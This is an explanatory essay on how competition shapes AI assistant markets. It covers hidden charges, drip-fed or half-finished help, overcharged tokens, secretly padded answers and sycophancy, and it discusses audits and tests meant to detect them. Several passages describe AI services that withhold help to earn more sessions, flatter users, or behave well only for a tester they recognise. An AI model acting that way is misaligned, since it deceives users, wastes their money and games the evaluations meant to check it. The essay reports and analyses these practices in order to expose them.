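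The practice lasts only if the condition holds for every provider, so one small rival can be enough to end it. A provider with 5% of users earns 15 cents by staying silent and $1 by warning users. The $1 figure assumes the warning reaches everyone, which Heidhues and colleagues call unrealistically extreme. If the provider keeps its plan free and cuts its hidden charge to $4, it still gains as long as the warning reaches a little over a tenth of users.

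If the hidden revenue comes from drip-feeding and the extra sessions cost $1 per user, the provider's margin falls to $2. It then needs half the market, instead of a third, to prefer silence.

Sophisticated users also make silence less profitable. They foresee a charge they can't avoid and stay away, so silent providers earn money only from naive users. With two equal providers, the practice ends once more than a third of users are sophisticated. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, by contrast, sophisticated users like the low price that naive users subsidize, which creates the curse of debiasing.

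### Services worth less than they cost

Now suppose the service is worth only $2 more than the alternative but still costs $3 to provide. A provider that reveals the charges can't sell it without losing money, so the condition always holds. Even with 100 equal providers, each earning 3 cents per user in the market, none reveals the charges, and users pay $6 for something worth $2. Sophisticated users don't change this, since they wouldn't buy the service anyway.

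New providers will keep entering such a market as long as their share of the hidden revenue covers the cost of setting up and advertising. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if an industry attracts many firms and still doesn't disclose what it hides, its product probably isn't worth what it costs. They also find that a firm will always reveal an extra that users would gladly pay for once they knew about it. But a lack of disclosure is weaker evidence against AI services, since a rival may say nothing only because users can't check its claims, as with the incomplete list of clauses in the lease.

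### How a good product can protect a bad one

An honest plan may not drive out a free plan with hidden charges. Suppose the four providers in the first example also sell an honest plan that finishes every job. It is worth $5 and costs $3 to provide, and competition keeps its price at $3. Sophisticated users buy it and come out $2 ahead. Naive users choose the free plan because they think it will leave them $4 ahead, but they end up $2 behind.

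Without the honest plan, all four providers would have disclosed the hidden charges, because a provider could gain by doing so. Now a warning would send naive users to the honest plan, on which no provider makes a profit. All four therefore stay silent. The honest plan also attracts the sophisticated users who would otherwise have put pressure on the free plan.

A company that sells mostly the honest plan still gains nothing from educating users if competition keeps its price at cost. To profit, it needs an advantage over its rivals. If it can provide the honest plan for $2 and its rivals can't do it for less than $3, it earns $1 on each user who switches. It will then expose the free plan unless it makes at least as much from its share of the hidden profits, which in this example requires having a third of the free plan's users.

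Heidhues and colleagues see this pattern in American investment funds. Many actively managed funds charge nothing upfront and earn their money from yearly fees that investors tend to overlook. Their number grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012, even though cheap index funds had become available. The argument assumes that most active funds are a worse deal, which some economists dispute. Vanguard, which specialises in index funds, has spent decades explaining their advantages, but its low margins gave it little reason to spend much on advertising them. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and had an advertising budget of $8 million.

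The example also depends on users having to pay for the honest plan. If a company offered it for free, naive users would compare $5 of help with $4 and choose the better plan, even without understanding the hidden charges. But the company would have to cover the $3 cost some other way, such as with money from business customers or investors.

### Is zero really the floor?

A provider could set a price below zero by paying people to use its assistant. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka explain in *Exploitative Innovation* (2016) why firms usually avoid this. Payments attract "arbitrageurs", who take the money and avoid the hidden charges. If a provider makes $3 from each ordinary user, a $1 voucher is profitable only if more than a third of the people who take it stay.

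Chinese companies used giveaways to attract chatbot users during the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026. The Information reported that Alibaba gave each user of its Qwen chatbot a voucher worth 25 yuan ($3.60). Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the companies behind the top apps together spent over $1.1 billion on holiday promotions. It also describes a 19-year-old delivery driver who ordered a free milk tea through Qwen and then went back to Doubao, a rival chatbot from ByteDance.

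Many others stayed for at least a few days. According to survey data reported by Pan and Goh of Reuters, Qwen had fewer than 10 million daily users in early February, 30 million at its peak and 22 million on 21 February. Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, attracted users with a 1 billion yuan giveaway and had the sharpest drop once the giveaway wound down. So providers can pay people to use their chatbots for a while, but some of the money goes to people who soon leave.

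Credits that can only buy AI use should attract fewer arbitrageurs than cash or tea. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, which makes the chatbot Kimi, and two financial companies launched a credit card that rewards spending with tokens. But McCallef (2026) points out in *Your Free AI Tokens Come With a Mystery Tab* that nobody has disclosed whether AI companies, banks or shops pay for such offers. If banks pay, the credits don't return any of the AI companies' hidden profits to users.

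Providers can also compete by improving the free plan. In the first example, a provider could spend up to $3 more per user on extra messages or a stronger model before losing money. Users get back only what the improvement is worth to them. If they value $3 of extra computing at $1, they recover a third of the hidden profit and the rest is wasted.

This kind of competition is also likely to favor improvements that users can see. A provider can advertise 20 messages a day instead of 10, which doubles the repairs a drip-fed user can get. Finishing each repair in one session would help just as much and use less computing, but it's harder to advertise and would cut the hidden revenue that pays for the plan.

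### Do free AI plans make enough money?

When the visible price is zero, the floor matters only if hidden revenue exceeds the cost of serving a user. ChatGPT's ads don't yet earn that much. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports estimates by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while answering that user's requests costs about $5. If ads were the only income, the model would predict a visible price of $4 a year. OpenAI charges free users nothing, so it already spends more on serving them than it earns from showing them ads.

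Those estimates date from October, and advertising has grown since. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a yearly rate of $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. The higher rate is $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in October, some of whom pay and see no ads. That is still half the estimated cost, and it follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

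Upgrades could close the gap. If two in a hundred free users moved to a $20-a-month plan for a year, they would bring in $4.80 per free user, before the cost of serving them. According to Rijo, OpenAI's projections imply revenue of about $40 per free user in 2030. If revenue reached that level and costs stayed near $5, the floor would matter a great deal.

But most of this income isn't hidden in the model's sense. Users can see ads, and many of those who upgrade know what they are buying. Only income from what users fail to anticipate, such as an upgrade they need because drip-feeding used up their messages, belongs in *a*.

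Heidhues and colleagues suggest that surprisingly high profits are a sign that a price floor matters. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). That loss doesn't settle whether a price floor matters for AI, because profits in their model exclude what a company spends on entering the market and finding customers, and a company can lose money overall while earning a margin on each user.

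### Which AI services are worth their cost?

A general assistant probably fits the valuable case for most regular users. If serving someone costs $5 a year, saving them about an hour of work is enough to justify the cost. In the model, a small rival then has good reason to expose hidden charges.

But the comparison is with the best alternative, which improves as assistants do. An assistant that takes three sessions to finish each repair may be far better than no assistant and still be worth less than its cost to someone who could use one that finishes in a single session. An app that charges a weekly fee users forget about, for a model they could use free elsewhere, clearly belongs in the wasteful case, and adding more such apps wouldn't make any of them more honest.

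Companion apps are harder to classify because the same app may be very valuable to one lonely user and leave another, who keeps trying to say goodbye, worse off.

### Inventing new hidden charges

*Exploitative Innovation*, by Heidhues and colleagues, compares a firm's incentives to invent hidden charges with its incentives to improve its product. If the visible price can fall freely, either kind of innovation pays only to the extent that rivals can't copy it. If the visible price is already at a floor, a firm may want its rivals to copy a hidden charge.

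The four equal providers in the first example can't keep a $6 charge hidden. One of them finds a style of half-finished reply that raises hidden revenue to $8. If the others can't copy it, they each still earn 75 cents by staying silent and $1 by revealing the charges, so one of them reveals the charges and the inventor's profit disappears. If they do copy it, they each earn $1.25 by staying silent, so none of them reveals the charges. The inventor would therefore pay up to $1.25 per user in the market to develop the style and then let its rivals use it for free.

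An improvement that everyone can copy has the opposite effect. If it makes the service worth $1 more to users, a provider can earn $2 instead of $1 by revealing the charges, and the charges don't stay hidden. Each provider then loses the $1.25 it earned by keeping quiet, so a provider would pay to prevent the improvement. An improvement worth only 20 cents would leave the charges hidden, but it wouldn't earn any provider more money.

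Suppose instead that one provider finds an improvement worth 10 cents that rivals can't copy. Using it in this market would reduce the provider's earnings from $1.25 per user to 10 cents, because rivals left without users would reveal the charges. But if the service were worth only $2, nobody could profit from revealing the charges. The improvement would then win the whole market and be worth $3.85 per user to its inventor. Firms can thus have more reason to improve a product that shouldn't exist than a useful one.

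These examples assume that a better product doesn't bring new users into the market. When it does, a provider gains something from an improvement even if every rival copies it. Heidhues and colleagues show that the provider still gains more from an equally small increase in everyone's hidden charges, as long as the visible price is below what a monopolist would choose.

Reply styles are easy to copy, since anyone can open a rival's free plan and read its answers. But the theory leaves out some reasons AI providers have to improve the models behind their free plans, because they also sell those models to subscribers and businesses.

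## Can users compare how much help they are getting?

A provider can study a rival's replies by opening a free account, but a user who wants to know which of two assistants finishes more jobs for $20 a month has to give both the same problems, count the sessions and check the results. Providers can also raise the effort or skill it takes to compare offers, which economists call obfuscation. Unlike shrouding, which relies on users who never think about a cost, obfuscation also works on users who know that offers differ and want the best one.

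### Why a seller would waste its customers' time

If comparing prices took longer, fewer buyers would find the cheapest offer and all sellers could charge more. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) shows that each seller also gains by slowing down its own customers, even without an agreement with the others.

Suppose two AI providers sell the same service, which is worth $12 a month more to users than it costs to provide. Half the users learn both providers' total prices, including top-ups and upgrades, without effort. The others need time worth $1 to work out one provider's total. The providers vary their prices at random, because a rival could undercut a predictable price.

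If providers can't slow users down, the paper's formulas give a highest price of $2.22 above cost. A user who finds that price would save $1 on average by checking the other provider, which equals the value of the time the check takes. At any higher price they would check, and the first provider would probably lose them.

Now suppose one provider charges slightly more than $2.22 and makes its total take slightly longer to work out. Ellison and Wolitzky assume that each extra minute of shopping bothers people a little more than the last. A user who has spent longer than expected is therefore a little less willing to check the other provider, and pays the extra few cents. The same tactic works whenever the highest price is below $12, so the highest price rises to $12, the most that users will pay.

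| Price above cost | Without obfuscation | With obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.74 | $4.00 |
| Highest | $2.22 | $12.00 |
| Average for users who compare without effort | $1.00 | $5.41 |
| Average for everyone else | $1.22 | $6.59 |

A user who finds the $12 price would save an average of $5.41 by checking the other provider. To discourage this second check, providers have to make it take at least $5.41 worth of the user's time. If each minute of shopping is only slightly more bothersome than the last, the first check takes nearly $5.41 worth of time too. Users then pay $6.59 on average and lose about $5.41 in time, which together use up the whole $12. Even users who compare without effort pay over five times as much as before.

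In this model, a tool that makes comparison easier doesn't lower prices, because providers respond by adding more delay. Competition itself causes this practice, since a monopolist has no rivals to lose customers to and so wouldn't add any delay.

The delay can also be the time users need to judge an aspect of quality, such as how many sessions an assistant needs for a repair. In another version of the model, users don't know how long a comparison should take and estimate it from their first experience. Someone who spent a whole evening checking whether one assistant had repaired a budget properly may assume that testing another would take as long.

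### When more rivals make things worse

In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, Carlin (2009) explains why prices for identical financial products can stay above cost, and even rise, as more firms enter. Complicated prices prevent some customers from learning which firm is cheapest. With more firms, each is less likely to be the cheapest and win the informed customers, so it gains more from keeping customers uninformed and makes its prices more complicated.

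*Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) studies buyers who judge a complicated offer by a sample because they can't grasp the whole. Suppose a steady assistant needs two sessions for every repair, while an erratic one needs one session for 60% of repairs and five for the rest, an average of 2.6. If users try each assistant once and keep the faster one, 60% choose the erratic assistant although it is slower on average. If a second erratic assistant enters, users choose the steady one only when both erratic ones take five sessions, so its share falls from 40% to 16%.

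In a crowded market, an impressive first result wins more users than good average results. In Spiegler's model, firms respond to more competition by obfuscating more instead of offering better prices, and buyers don't benefit. The model fits someone who chooses an assistant after one trial better than someone who brings it 30 problems a month.

### Memory modules for a dollar

Online sellers of computer parts used several of these tactics. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small shops that found most of their customers through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers by price. At first the ranking ignored delivery charges, and some shops advertised a memory module for $1, then added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch responded by requiring every shop to offer standard delivery for at most $11. One shop then warned customers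 that orders with standard delivery might take two weeks to arrive.

Ellison and Ellison collected hourly prices from May 2000 to May 2001 and matched them with sales from a company that ran two of these shops. Buyers reacted strongly to the price they could see. A 1% increase in the price of the cheapest modules cut their sales by roughly 17% to 33%, depending on the type, and dropping from first to seventh place on one list cut sales by 83%. With customers this sensitive, a simple pricing rule would predict markups of only 3% to 6% of the sale price, but the company's markups averaged about 12%.

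The shop's markups were between −2.5% and 4.3% on its cheapest modules, but about 24% to 27% on its best ones. The cheap listing attracted buyers, and the shop used its pages to steer them towards better versions. A lower price also attracted the buyers least willing to upgrade. When one of the shops was first on a list for larger modules, the cheapest version made up 63% of its sales, compared with 35% when the shop was tenth. Cutting the visible price therefore brought in less profitable customers, which discouraged further cuts.

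Sellers also had little reason to improve the cheapest product. Ellison and Ellison heard that most modules at the top of the list were much more likely to cause problems than modules that sometimes cost only $1 or $2 more wholesale. But a shop that advertised a decent module at a fair price would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers.

These sales figures come from one company and are more than 25 years old. Its average profit on the smaller modules was still only about $5 to $10 each, so obfuscation seems to have raised a thin margin without ending competition. Pricewatch later ranked offers by price including delivery, which appeared to work. Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that sellers in this market fully offset the effect of easier search the way sellers in their model do. But Ellison and Ellison (2017) argue that easier price search has given firms more reason to obfuscate.

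### Bigger allowances and unfinished jobs

Users can also quickly compare the monthly fees and usage allowances of AI subscriptions. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan and announced a smaller allowance for some subscribers to its $200 plan. A month later, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it cancelled that reduction and, on its Pro 100 and Pro 500 plans, doubled the allowance for Codex, its programming tool, and Work, which handles longer tasks such as preparing documents. It gave no reason. Pressure from rivals, complaints or cheaper computing could explain the change, but OpenAI evidently thought subscribers cared about their allowances.

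A plan that allows more sessions can still solve fewer problems for the same fee. Suppose two plans each cost $20 a month. One allows 60 sessions, and its assistant takes an average of 2.5 sessions to solve a problem, so a subscriber can solve 24 problems at 83 cents each. The other allows 40 sessions but takes an average of 1.2 per problem, so a subscriber can solve 33 problems at 60 cents each. Users can look up the fee and the allowance, but providers don't publish the number of sessions per solved problem.

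Users could try to estimate this number, but a model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce a complete answer one day and half an answer the next. Suppose one assistant finishes 60% of problems in the first session and another finishes 50%. If a user gives each problem to only one of them, they need about 385 problems per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. At 30 problems a month, that takes more than two years. If the rates are 90% and 50%, about 17 problems per assistant are enough. A regular user can therefore notice severe rationing within weeks but might never notice mild rationing.

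The assistants would also change during the test. Between 22 September and 26 October, OpenAI announced at least five changes to the models in ChatGPT. After the last one, some subscribers using a default setting in Work would get a different model. Users who don't read release notes got no notice of these changes. OpenAI also can't announce accidental changes in advance, such as January's mistaken cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's Extended setting.

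Some of OpenAI's product changes increase the number of sessions and others reduce it. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to begin an answer and add further findings without another prompt, which may save the user a follow-up. That month OpenAI also began testing a Codex feature that suggests the user's next message, which they can accept by pressing Tab. The message counts towards the usage limit once they send it. Users are probably less likely to notice how many follow-ups they need when each one takes so little effort.

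Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, do little to help users make this comparison. Most give a model a set problem to solve and score the result, so they measure what the model can do rather than whether it will finish a user's task. An assistant that repairs all six broken formulas in a budget spreadsheet when told to can get full marks, even if it repairs only two when a user simply asks for a working budget.

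### Bills that customers can't check

A developer who pays by the token knows how many tokens the provider has charged for, but usually can't tell whether the model needed that many. Billing is therefore a credence good, like the mechanic's diagnosis. The reported count may also be wrong. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

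Competition can increase the temptation to overreport tokens. A provider that charges 20% less per token than an honest rival, but reports 25% more tokens for the same answer, earns just as much. Customers who compare only the price per token will choose it, much as Pricewatch's users clicked on the $1 module.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also consider a provider that has to reveal how likely its model was to produce each token, so that customers can challenge an implausible count. The longest plausible split of a text into tokens is too hard to compute in general, but the researchers found a shortcut that still lets the provider overcharge. With a small Llama model, it overcharged customers by up to 11.2% when the model was free to use fairly unlikely tokens. Under the strictest limit they tested, the figure fell to 0.28%. The researchers show that this fraud is possible but don't accuse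 any provider of it.

Charging by the character removes this opportunity, because "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it. The paper proves that if a bill adds up a price for each token, only basing each token's price on its characters removes the incentive to misreport. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages a quarter of a token per character could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep roughly the same average margin. It would earn less on text that needs more tokens per character, as many non-English answers do. The provider could still earn more by making the model wordier.

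In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study providers that count tokens honestly but secretly make a model write more. They tried five methods on four downloadable models. Each method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of less than two percentage points. With a hidden instruction to explain more, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-5.6 rated 97% of a sample of those answers as natural.

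The increases are so large partly because the ordinary answers were very short. One method made answers 720 times as long, and the researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so that model's ordinary answers must have averaged fewer than six tokens. Customers would almost certainly notice if a provider made a thousand-word answer ten times as long.

The researchers' audit, published in September 2026, looks for models already made to write at length, which have little room to write more. The tester sends 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request that encourages a longer answer. A question scores one point if the answer grows by no more than about 60%, and two if it doesn't grow at all. A service fails if its three highest-scoring questions total at least three points. In laboratory tests, honest services failed less than 2% of the time on average, though one model failed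 7.3% of the time when its only extra instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

Seven of 15 third-party services offering OpenAI's GPT models failed the audit. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't prove that any of them lengthened answers deliberately. Their results also suggest that the newer models may simply write longer answers by default. None of the four services advertising the older GPT-4o mini failed, but six of the eight advertising GPT-5.4 or its mini version did. Running the audit on the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help settle the question.

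Customers may not get the model they pay for. Chen and colleagues cite earlier audits of commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to AI models. Those audits found gateways switching models without telling customers, and billing deviations of up to 62.8%.

The audit can't detect half-finished help, because it counts a much longer second answer as a sign of honesty. If an assistant fixes two formulas when asked normally and six when asked for more, the increase counts in its favor, even though it could also be a sign of rationing.

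### Letting software do the comparing

A personal AI assistant could compare offers and avoid hidden charges for its user, but this might leave other people worse off. In the $13 plan example, suppose half the naive users get an assistant that avoids top-ups for them. The provider's average top-up income per customer then falls from $7 to $3.50, so the plan's price rises to $16.50. Naive users without an assistant now pay $26.50 in total instead of $23.

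In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) looked for this effect in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The rental contract included a pre-selected extra costing up to $12, which renters could cancel online before a deadline stated deep in the terms. Without an assistant, renters cancelled in time in 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised this to 97%, and one that could only advise them raised it to 93%.

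In the simulation, when half the renters received assistants that could cancel, those renters initially spent $13.30 a day less than they would have otherwise. Sellers then lowered their fees and raised their daily rates by an average of $4.40, which reduced the saving to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from the assistants making sure their users booked a car instead of paying for taxis. The simulation found no clear harm to people without assistants, who spent about 40 cents a day more, with an uncertainty range from 60 cents less to $1.30 more.

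Real customers may fare worse, because the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, while a field study that Huang and Xiao cite found that at most 1% of shoppers open such terms. In a variant of the simulation where renters didn't read the terms, people without assistants spent an estimated $5.60 more a day, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

Sellers can also obstruct assistants. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with assistants cancelled in time in no more than 13% of rentals. Ellison and Ellison describe a case from 2001, when Yahoo's shopping search listed five memory modules first because the sellers had tricked it into reading their prices as zero. An AI provider could similarly block automated accounts, or finish every job for a tool it recognises as a tester.

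Software can easily check a price or a cancellation, but judging whether help is complete often takes as much skill as giving it. To detect that two clauses are missing from the tenant's list, a tool has to find them in the lease, so the tenant could have asked that tool to read the lease instead.

### What a measure of complete help would contain

A usable measure would be the money, sessions and minutes a user spends per correctly solved problem, including those spent on failed attempts. The tester would need problems with known complete answers, such as a lease in which a lawyer has planted six unusual clauses. The test would penalize wrong fixes and padding, because otherwise an assistant could score well by listing everything it could think of.

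The requests should sound like ordinary users' requests and go through the product customers buy, with its private instructions in place, on each of its plans. To detect withheld help, the tester would word each problem in two ways, as in the test with the broken budget. One would be a user's normal request, and the other would be an instruction to finish everything at once.

Repeating each problem several times would show how much an assistant's answers vary and prevent one lucky result from deciding the comparison. The tester would also have to record the date, model and settings, and repeat the test after major updates. Keeping the problems secret and replacing them regularly would make it harder for providers to train their models for the test.

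With 200 problems, two wordings and five repetitions, the tester would hold 2,000 conversations with each assistant. If each conversation took three sessions at $0.10 per session, the total would be $600 per assistant, before paying experts to write the problems and mark the answers. That is far too much for someone choosing a $20 plan, but a consumer organisation could afford it. Providers could run the same test themselves, but customers could not check the published scores.

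## Does competition reward the help users need or the help they like?

Even a trusted test of how completely assistants help would put pressure on providers only if users chose the assistants that scored best. But users also choose what they enjoy, and they can divide their time between several assistants. Under these conditions, competition makes services worse in some economic models and better in others.

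### When rivals compete for time

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) studies free services that earn money from users' time. Each provider chooses how "addictive" to make its service. In the paper's definition, a more addictive service is worth less to the user overall but makes each further minute more valuable. Drip-feeding fits this description, because a user halfway through a repair has received less help so far and has more to gain from continuing. Users in the model are not deceived, since they see how addictive each service is before they join.

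As an example based on the formulas behind the paper's charts, suppose a user spends t hours a day with an assistant that wastes the first d hours. The help is worth $10 × (1 − e^−(t−d)), and the user values each hour of their own time at $5. With a single assistant that wastes no time, this user would choose 42 minutes a day.

| Time the user has each day | Providers | Minutes each one wastes | User's daily gain |
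|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 1 | 0 | $1.53 |
| 42 minutes | 2 | 5 | $1.07 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 18 | $0 |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 10 | $0.72 |

If the user has only 42 minutes, a single provider gets all of them anyway and gains nothing by wasting any. With two providers, each can take minutes from the other by being slower, because the user spends longer with the assistant that has more help left to give. Both waste time up to the point where the user would do just as well to drop one of them. Two assistants that wasted no time would be worth $2.39 a day to this user, but competition reduces that to less than the user gained from a single provider.

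If a user has an hour to spend, a provider with no rivals can keep the user longer by wasting time, and it does so until the user gains nothing from the assistant. Competition reduces the waste in this case, because a user who can switch to another assistant will tolerate less of it.

Competition is therefore harmful when time is scarce. Adding providers also makes time scarcer, because users have to divide it among more services. Ichihashi and Kim show that, with enough providers and a further condition on how valuable the first minutes are, users would be better off if the providers coordinated instead of competing.

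The result depends on people using several services whose benefits add up. If users could join only one, they would pick a service that wasted nothing. Repairing a broken spreadsheet is close to that case, because once one assistant has fixed it, another's half-finished repair is worthless. The model fits companion apps better, since a person may enjoy talking to several characters in one evening.

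Charging a fixed price removes the waste, because providers earn nothing from extra minutes. But users may still be worse off. In the 42-minute example, two providers would each charge 86 cents a day, leaving the user 68 cents ahead instead of $1.07. Charging by usage wouldn't remove the waste, because providers would still earn more from longer visits.

Limiting how long people can use these services helps in some cases. A total limit of 42 minutes would stop a single provider from wasting time, but two providers would still compete for those minutes. A suitable limit on each service would stop both providers from doing so. Users have no reason to set such limits for themselves, because one person's limit doesn't change what providers offer everyone. The message cap on a free AI plan works a little like a limit on each service, unless the provider sells upgrades to users who reach it.

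Rivals can also make a provider more careful with its users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that weighs immediate income against users' satisfaction, which affects whether they return. If people who leave are less likely to come back, perhaps because a rival is more addictive, the app earns less, but its best strategy may be to satisfy users more. But satisfaction in the model depends on how users experience each visit, so a pleasant conversation could count as much as one that solves their problem.

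### When success ends the sale

A dating service loses two subscribers when it matches them successfully. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) ask in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* when such a business would choose a less effective way of matching people. An AI provider faces the same conflict between helping a subscriber and keeping one when the subscriber will cancel once a dispute with a landlord is over.

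In INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, two of the researchers recall a recruiting executive whose firm satisfied clients faster than its sales team could replace them. In response, the firm tried out less effective technology. The researchers don't accuse matchmakers in general of doing this deliberately.

Research on matchmakers has found that one that can charge high prices has less reason to match people well, while intense competition gives it more reason to do so. Suppose a service could solve a customer's problem in one month instead of four, and could charge $30 extra for the speed. If it makes a profit of $20 a month from each customer, working faster earns it $30 but loses it $60 from the three later months. If competition has cut its profit to $2 a month, it loses only $6 for the same $30.

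Competition does less to protect customers who are in no hurry. If they would pay only $3 extra for speed, even the service that makes $2 a month earns more by taking four months. Wu and colleagues similarly found that competing matchmakers can end up using ineffective technology when customers are patient. Competition therefore protects an AI user with a court deadline better than one learning Spanish with no deadline.

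Matchmakers also have a reason to delay matches that mostly doesn't apply to AI providers. Each couple that leaves a dating service makes it less useful to the people who remain, whereas an assistant can help someone fix a budget even if nobody else uses it.

Without competition, knowing more about customers may make the problem worse. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, finds that more data can let a monopoly matchmaker deliberately worsen its matches so that people search for longer.

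The INSEAD article recommends commissions, or a large upfront fee that covers a longer period. Under a yearly AI plan, the provider would keep the same fee whether it settled the landlord dispute in January or April, and settling it in one session would cost less. The provider would still want the customer to renew, but customers are more likely to renew if the help was good.

### When providers' biases cancel out

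*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It shows that a user can get nearly ideal help from a group of providers even if none of them has the user's interests at heart.

In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI models owned by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each one's model adds 0.2 to its own drug's score and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's. The two biases cancel when the scores are averaged.

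The general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. Let u be what an outcome is worth to the user and Uᵢ what it is worth to provider i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to one, and a constant c, such that for every possible outcome

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε.

The number ε measures how far the best average is from the user's interests. In one version of the model, providers decide how their assistants will respond, and the user tests all the assistants and picks the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would offer, minus 2ε.

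This holds because any provider could offer the ideal help and win the user. If none of them does, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one, so the present outcome also scores at least as high on every weighted average of their interests. One of those averages nearly matches the user's interests, so the present outcome can't be much worse for the user than the ideal one. The error ε counts twice because the average can be off by ε for each of the two outcomes.

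The guarantee doesn't protect the user if every provider gains from the same delay. Suppose prompt help is worth 1 to the user and 0.5 to each provider, while delayed help is worth 0.5 to the user and 1 to each provider. Any weighted average of the providers' values is then higher for delayed help and differs from the user's values by 0.5. The user is therefore guaranteed only 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is less than the 0.5 they get from delayed help.

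In this model, a provider cares about what the user ends up doing, whoever gave the advice. A drug company, for example, profits from a prescription even if a rival's assistant suggested it. If AI providers gained from delay in the same way, none would stop delaying help. But they earn most of their money from their own users. As with hidden charges, a provider with a small share of the market could gain by ending the delay and winning its rivals' customers. Ordinary competition could therefore end a delay that users can see, even where the guarantee fails.

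A rival with a different source of income can restore the guarantee. A provider that charges regular customers a flat fee loses money on every extra session, so it benefits from prompt help, as they do. If this provider values prompt help at 1 and delayed help at 0.5, giving it all the weight reduces ε to zero. Adding one such provider can do more for users than adding ten that earn money from delay.

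Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI models can come closer to people's views than any single model. They had a model score 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that described an ordinary person, then score them again using 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination of those versions matched the original scores with about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For average human ratings of films, the reduction was over 70%. A simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version, so the improvement depended on the weights. Combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls more closely than the best single model did.

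The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably.

These experiments support the idea that varied mistakes can cancel out, but they don't measure providers' commercial interests. Rewording a prompt may make one model too strict and another too lenient. But providers that profit from extra sessions are all pushed in the same direction, and averaging can't remove a bias they share. The theory also assumes that users can work out which assistant serves them best, which is hard when the missing help concerns two clauses in a lease.

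### Do users reward flattery?

Researchers have tested users' preferences for sycophancy more thoroughly than their preferences for complete help. Sycophancy includes flattering users, siding with them, and favoring arguments for what they already think. It is a useful parallel to rationed help because people may enjoy an answer that serves them badly.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

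In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. These results suggest that providers that compete for good ratings and returning users have a reason to flatter.

But the second experiment compared an approving chatbot with an unusually harsh one. The researchers instructed the first to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the second to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the first because the second condemned them, and might have liked a balanced chatbot just as much. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

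Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. They gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, estimate a tax bill or share a sum with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to the ordinary chatbot, the more flattering one or neither.

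The ordinary chatbot already flattered people, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to grow. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap stayed about the same as with no chatbot.

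Participants rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but they give providers no reason to add more flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was leaning toward than against it, and this imbalance had not grown or shrunk significantly since 2024. Competition doesn't seem to be making models more flattering, but it hasn't made them neutral.

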